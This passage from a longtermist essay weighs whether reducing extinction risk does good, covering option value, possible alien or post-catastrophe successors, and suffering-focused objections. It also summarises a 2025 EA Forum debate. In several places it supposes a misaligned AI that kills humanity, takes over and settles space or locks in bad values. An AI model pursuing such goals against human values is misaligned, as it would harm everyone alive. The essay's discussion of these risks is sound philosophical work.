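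Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model of insects and people, for example, already assumes a probability that humanity will eventually improve the welfare of wild animals, so adding a bonus for successors' freedom to help wild animals would count that help twice. The model doesn't cover the option of stopping, because it gives the value of a future in which settlement goes ahead. They therefore discuss separately the possibility that successors will decide against settlement.

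The comparison with finance leads to the same conclusion. In CK's letter, which the blog Marginal Revolution published in 2019, humanity holds a call option and has also sold a put option. The call gives it the gains if the future is good. A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price, so whoever has sold one bears the loss if the price falls, as humanity does if the future is bad. Together, the two are the same as simply owning the future:

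V = max(V, 0) − max(−V, 0)

CK accepts that the more likely an evil future is, the less humanity's position resembles an option. A commenter on the forum post where technicalities linked to the letter suggests that later generations' control over whether the world continues is like a put option that humanity owns. That option would cancel the losses from the put humanity has sold, but only in futures where later generations chose to use it.

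The same comment warns against using the standard formulas for pricing options, because they assume that traders can buy and sell the underlying asset, and nobody can buy or sell the future. It recommends an ordinary expected utility calculation instead, which involves listing the futures that might follow survival, estimating what successors would actually do in each, and valuing the results. If the list already includes successors who notice and correct their mistakes, and successors who decide to stay at home, the calculation already counts the option value.

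## What follows for work on extinction risk

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz make such a calculation, though mostly in words. They call the option value argument "hardly conclusive" but still judge that preventing extinction does good in expectation on many moral views. Most of their reasons would hold even if successors could never decide to stop.

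### What a little kindness could do

One reason is that successors will probably share some of one's reflected preferences and will seldom want the exact opposite. Even a little kindness on their part could then matter a great deal, because people usually produce far more of something when they aim for it than when it is a side effect. If successors build digital minds to work for them, they will design those minds to be productive, and any happiness or misery the minds feel will be a side effect. Minds designed purely to be happy could contain vastly more happiness for the same resources.

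For example, suppose successors spend 99 per cent of their resources on themselves, and each of those percentage points causes suffering worth −1 as a side effect. They spend the last 1 per cent on creating very happy minds, which are worth 1,000. The total is 1,000 − 99 = 901, even though these successors are almost entirely selfish. Cruel people could create misery just as efficiently, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect kind people to control far more resources than cruel ones.

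Critics with suffering-focused views reply that this sum is a mistake. They think no amount of happiness makes up for sufficiently intense suffering, so the 1,000 doesn't cancel the 99. In support, they point out that simply adding up happiness and subtracting suffering has an awkward result. A world full of flourishing people who never suffer could count as worse than a world in which even more people know nothing but agony, provided that the second world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living.

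The sum may also be too optimistic for someone who cares about more than suffering. Perhaps a very good life needs freedom, friendship, variety and contact with reality all at once, while pain alone is enough to make a life terrible. Kind successors might then easily fail to create anything of great value. If they had only a one in twenty chance of succeeding, and otherwise created nothing of value, their efforts would be worth 50 on average, which would not make up for the 99.

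### If someone else settles space

The argument so far has assigned extinction a value of zero, which assumes that the universe would stay empty without people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or aliens might spread into the region that humanity would have used. They expect such settlers to share fewer of our reflected preferences, which probably depend in part on human culture and the human brain. Several readers of an early draft disagreed and thought that their own reflected preferences wouldn't depend on being human.

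Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine two people, Ana and Chris. Ana thinks human settlement of space would be bad on the whole. If she expects even worse non-human settlement to follow extinction, she no longer sees extinction as neutral and has less reason to prefer it to survival. Chris thinks human settlement would be good. Expecting non-human settlers gives him a stronger reason to prevent extinction if they would do harm, and a weaker one if they would do good, but not as much as people would.

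Ana would want humanity to survive only if non-human settlement of space would be sufficiently worse than human settlement. Let p be the probability that non-humans settle space if humanity dies out, and let x be how many times as bad their settlement would be. If human settlement is worth −100 and surviving humans are sure to settle, survival is worth −100 and extinction is worth −100px. Survival is better only if px is greater than 1, so x must be greater than 1/p.

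If p is 25 per cent, Ana should prefer survival only if non-human settlement would be more than four times as bad as human settlement. At three times as bad, extinction is worth −75 and survival −100, so she should still think survival worse. At five times as bad, extinction is worth −125, so she should prefer survival. The threshold is probably a little higher than four. A new species on Earth would need millions of years to develop the technology, and aliens might arrive billions of years from now, so either would reach less of the universe than people could. If they could reach only 80 per cent as much, their settlement would have to be more than five times as bad for each region settled.

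It is hard to say whether aliens would be that bad. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and, in part, to animals, and aliens might not do the same. But humans have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they are unusually prone to planned violence for a primate. Any species that evolved to cooperate might be about as compassionate as humans.

Aliens' indifference to our values also limits how bad their settlement could be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that aliens' aims would mostly be unrelated to ours, so they would create less of what we value and less of what we hate. Suppose human settlers would create 40 units of good and 60 of harm, for a total of −20. Suppose aliens would create half as much altogether, with a ratio of good to harm half as favourable. They would create 12.5 units of good and 37.5 of harm, for a total of −25. That is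 only 1.25 times as bad, so Ana should prefer survival only if p is above 80 per cent. If she counted only the harm, alien settlement would be better than human settlement, and she would have no reason to prefer survival at any value of p.

The option to stop is also less valuable if aliens might take the space that successors leave by staying on Earth. Suppose the successors' settlement would be worth −100, and that if they stay home there is a 10 per cent chance that aliens arrive and do three times as much harm. Staying home is then worth −30 instead of zero, so giving up the settlement prevents 70 units of harm instead of 100.

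The condition is easiest to meet if a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human values, causes the extinction. Such an AI would probably settle space itself, so p is close to 1 and AI settlement needs to be only slightly worse than human settlement. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it would be worse on nearly all moral views. But someone who cares mainly about suffering might suspect that an AI without human interests would create slightly fewer minds that can suffer.

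### Suffering that is already there

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also roughly estimate how much existing suffering people could relieve in space, for someone who cares only about reducing harm. They give a 20 per cent chance that the universe is already full of things that matter morally. If it is, they guess that kind successors would devote a quarter of their altruistic resources to reducing harm among those things. They guess too that 40 times as many resources will go to kind aims as to cruel ones. On these figures, successors would relieve about twice as much harm as cruel people would create.

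The answer depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1. If only ten times as many resources go to kind aims as to cruel ones, successors create about twice as much harm as they relieve. The harm created equals the harm relieved at a ratio of 21 to 1. One critic considers 10 to 1 the most anyone could justify, because many well-meaning people would try to help by filling space with more life, including lives of intense suffering.

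Wild animal suffering is an example of how easily this could happen. If humanity survives, it might one day relieve the suffering of wild animals on Earth, and this is among the better reasons for someone with a suffering-focused view to want humanity to survive. But people might also spread wildlife to other planets or simulate it on computers. A one in a million chance that they do so on the scale of a million Earths adds, in expectation, as many wild animals as Earth has now, so even relieving all wild animal suffering on Earth might not make up for it.

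### Disasters that leave survivors

Work that reduces the risk of extinction, such as improving disease surveillance or making treaties on nuclear weapons, also has other effects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that a pandemic or a nuclear war is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. The survivors might rebuild with worse values or race each other to develop dangerous technology. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such disasters has half as much long-term benefit as preventing extinction. Work on extinction risk often promotes peace and cooperation too, which should help people make wiser decisions about powerful technology.

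In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor weighs these benefits against the risks of settling space. After talking to people who had studied the matter, Gloor estimated about an 80 to 93 per cent chance that a very large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay space settlement. So for someone who thinks settlement is bad, the main effects of preventing the catastrophe are to make settlement somewhat more likely and to leave it to today's civilisation instead of one rebuilt by survivors.

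The calculation is the same as for aliens, with the survivors' descendants in their place. If there is an 80 per cent chance of recovery, preventing the catastrophe reduces expected harm only if the rebuilt civilisation would do more than 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much harm as ours. If the chance is 93 per cent, the threshold falls to about 1.08 times. Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse than ours, but tentatively doubts that it would be worse by enough to meet the threshold. But the threshold is so low that a modest change of opinion about what the survivors would be like could reverse that conclusion.

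The side effects of work on extinction risk can therefore matter more than its effect on extinction itself. Five newcomers to the subject criticised Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article as an exercise, and each gave their own view at the end. One thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that a button which reduced extinction risk and changed nothing else would do good in expectation, but a 75 per cent chance that actual work on extinction risk, taken as a whole, did good. The second figure was higher mostly because real projects include making AI safe and preventing disasters from which humanity would recover.

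This is a good argument for many existing projects, but a weaker one for choosing them over others. Someone who mainly wants more international cooperation could promote it directly. Someone who fears a nuclear war that leaves survivors should look for the best way to prevent one, which may not be the best way to prevent extinction.

### Which work to support

People who disagree about whether survival is good can still agree on much practical work. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. A project that makes the future better by 0.1 if humanity survives is worth 0.08, whether the future would otherwise be worth 5 or −5. A project that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.05 if the future is worth 5, but −0.05 if it is worth −5. The first project is a safer choice for someone who doesn't know whether the future will be good.

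In *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, Oswald-Drummond recommends that people today spend some of their resources on preventing the worst outcomes and on improving the future in case humanity survives. This recommendation follows from the weakness of the stopping option, whatever one thinks of extinction.

Gloor's doubts about preventing extinction apply to pandemics and nuclear war, but much less to AI. A misaligned AI would probably settle space anyway, and might create huge numbers of suffering minds because they were useful. An AI that cared about suffering would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid creating them. Gloor therefore thinks work on aligning AI with human values is probably good even on downside-focused views, though its results could vary widely because it also makes near misses more likely. The most promising projects would also reduce the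 chance of near misses.

Gloor also thinks people with downside-focused views should consider other people's values as well as their own. Many people care deeply about humanity's survival, and extinction would kill everyone alive. Preventing it can be part of a fair compromise between moral views, in which people also work specifically on reducing s-risks to offset any harm.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more enthusiastic. They think work on extinction risk should be a key part of what longtermists do, because people know of specific dangers this century and have reasonably good ideas for reducing them. Averting extinction also makes a difference for millions of years, while the effects of trying to improve people's values might soon fade. But they recommend other projects to people with very disvalue-focused views.

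Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider someone with a strongly disvalue-focused view who is very unlikely to change her mind and who, after reflection, would still want the opposite of what most people want in some respects. They think that even she would probably find targeted work on extinction risk "somewhat unexciting or neutral", and that she should still favour preventing extinction by misaligned AI. Given the critics' arguments, this looks optimistic, because her verdict depends on aliens and survivors of a catastrophe being worse than today's civilisation by a large enough factor.

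### Why not to raise the risk

Gloor, Oswald-Drummond, and the suffering-focused critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz all reject the conclusion that someone who thinks survival would be bad should make extinction more likely, although the arithmetic may seem to support it.

An attempt to cause extinction would probably leave survivors, whose descendants could still settle space, perhaps with worse values than people have today. In that case, the attempt would have killed billions of people and made an s-risk more likely.

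The damage would be great even without a catastrophe. If people came to associate concern about suffering with plans to kill everyone, they would stop listening to anyone who wanted to reduce suffering. This would badly set back work on s-risks, which depends on persuading governments, companies and researchers to take these risks seriously.

The case for cooperating with people who have other values is also strong. Nearly everyone wants to live, and many people hope humanity has a long future. Someone who tried to impose extinction on them could hardly expect them to make room for her concerns. She might also be wrong about ethics or the future. When an argument supports doing something that almost every moral tradition condemns, the argument is much more likely to be wrong than all of those traditions are.

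During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), an online debate about extinction, the forum user John Salter wrote in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) that the far future looked bad on average on the present course. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to the development of advanced AI, asked why Salter didn't work to increase the risk of extinction. Salter answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing people. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, added that people can still argue openly that work on extinction risk does no good. Persuading someone not to fund a project doesn't break those rules.

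### The debate week of March 2025

The debate, held from 17 to 23 March, was about whether the next available person or pound would do more good by making extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. Tremlett explained that "we" meant intelligent life that began on Earth, including digital minds. This definition caused some confusion, because an AI might kill every human and still count as a survivor. Tremlett later proposed counting a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value as extinction.

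In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held during the debate week, William MacAskill pointed out that on the definition that includes AI, most work on AI safety improves the future and doesn't prevent extinction. Two people who want the same research could therefore vote on opposite sides.

Several participants in the discussion thread relied on some form of option value. One felt more comfortable leaving responsibility to wiser successors, and worried that people who tried to improve the future now would lock in their own values. Another was happy to leave the future to the many people who would have time to look after it if humanity avoided extinction. Maxime Riché replied by asking whether people could also prevent the extinction of intelligent life by creating a misaligned AI that locked in bad values. On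 the debate's definition they could, so survival alone doesn't ensure that wiser people, or any people, will make the decision.

Another participant objected that keeping options open probably isn't enough, because people may never consider better futures if nobody thinks about how to bring them about. This is also a problem for option value in the wider sense, since successors can choose a better course only if someone has thought of it.

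Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, made a similar point with numbers in the symposium. Suppose the chance of extinction is 90 per cent, the future people would reach by default is worth 1, and the best possible future is worth 1,000. The expected value of the future is then 0.1. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 1. Ensuring that any surviving civilisation reached the best future would raise it to 100, even if the risk of extinction stayed the same.

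John concluded that someone should work only on extinction if it was ten times as tractable, meaning that the same effort would achieve ten times as large a share of the goal. But in the figures, preventing extinction adds 0.9 and reaching the best future adds 99.9, so work on extinction would have to be 111 times as tractable.

John argued that people can't avoid the problem by leaving the future to their successors, because the example already assumes that the successors will reach only a thousandth of what is possible. Colbourn asked in reply why preventing extinction now would mean losing the rest forever. If successors might later learn how to do much better, their default future is worth more than 1, and the case for working on extinction is stronger. John's conclusion therefore depends on pessimism about whether to trust successors, just as the option value argument depends on optimism.

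Riché raised a different doubt, about whether humanity's survival makes much difference to how the universe turns out. Riché estimated that if humanity died out, other civilisations would eventually use at least 84 per cent of the resources humanity would have used. If they used them about as well as people would, extinction would lose at most 16 per cent of the value that Chris, the optimist, hopes for. The estimate assumes evidential decision theory, on which a choice counts partly as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. MacAskill agreed that other civilisations could make preventing extinction less important, by up to a factor of ten, but doubted that people should treat humanity as no better or worse than a random civilisation.

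### Whether trusting successors is arbitrary

All these estimates require someone to judge what successors or aliens would be like. The forum user David Mathers answered the debate question with "I genuinely have no idea", and DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial altruistic perspective in the thread.

A participant in another forum discussion took this doubt further. Someone had defended preventing extinction on the grounds that it preserves humanity's ability to solve problems, whatever happens to welfare. The sceptic answered that, for anyone who cares about all sentient beings equally, this ability is worth keeping only if people will eventually use it to do more good than harm. The sceptic saw no better reason to believe this than the opposite, and thought either belief rested on arbitrary judgement calls. One could value the existence of humanity's descendants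 for its own sake, but that would put them ahead of the beings they might harm. The sceptic preferred to set the distant future aside and help animals that are suffering now.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that strong ignorance about whether the long-term future will be good makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than funding some global health charities. If good and bad futures cancel each other out, only the benefits to people alive today are left, and a health charity may save more lives for the same money.

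The best answer to the sceptic is that the value of survival and the value of the stopping option depend on different judgements. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's worked example, survival with the option is worth (205g − 105) / 2, where g is the chance of good successors. Suppose we can only narrow g to between 30 and 70 per cent on the evidence. Survival could then be worth anything from −21.75 to 19.25, and the sceptic is right that choosing a figure within that range would be fairly arbitrary.

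But the option alone is worth 5g, which is positive throughout the range, from 1.5 to 3.5. Good successors would cancel this value if they wrongly gave up one good settlement in ten. That threshold doesn't depend on g, because only good successors ever use the option, rightly or wrongly. So whether the option does more good than harm depends on how often careful, well-meaning people would get the answer wrong after long study, not on who will hold power.

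That is still a judgement, but it isn't arbitrary. The sceptic makes a similar one when trusting today's research on animal pain enough to act on it. The comparison is imperfect, because people can check quite soon whether a hen in a larger cage is better off, but nobody can check a verdict on a galaxy before people settle the galaxy. Successors might well be wrong more than 10 per cent of the time.

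MacAskill's remarks in the symposium about other civilisations suggest a further reply. If people can make humanity's future better or worse by what they do now, it must be possible to tell a promising civilisation from an unpromising one. They should then be able to form some view of how humanity compares with a civilisation picked at random. This doesn't show that humanity is better than average, and it won't persuade someone who doubts that people can predictably improve the future.

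For anyone who does think so, the example gives a reason to act even if she hasn't decided whether survival is good. Raising g by ten percentage points makes survival worth 10.25 more, whether g started at 30 or 60 per cent. She would still have to know which projects make good successors more likely. Tremlett was uneasy about trying to shape the future beyond ensuring there is one, because visions of it that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today.
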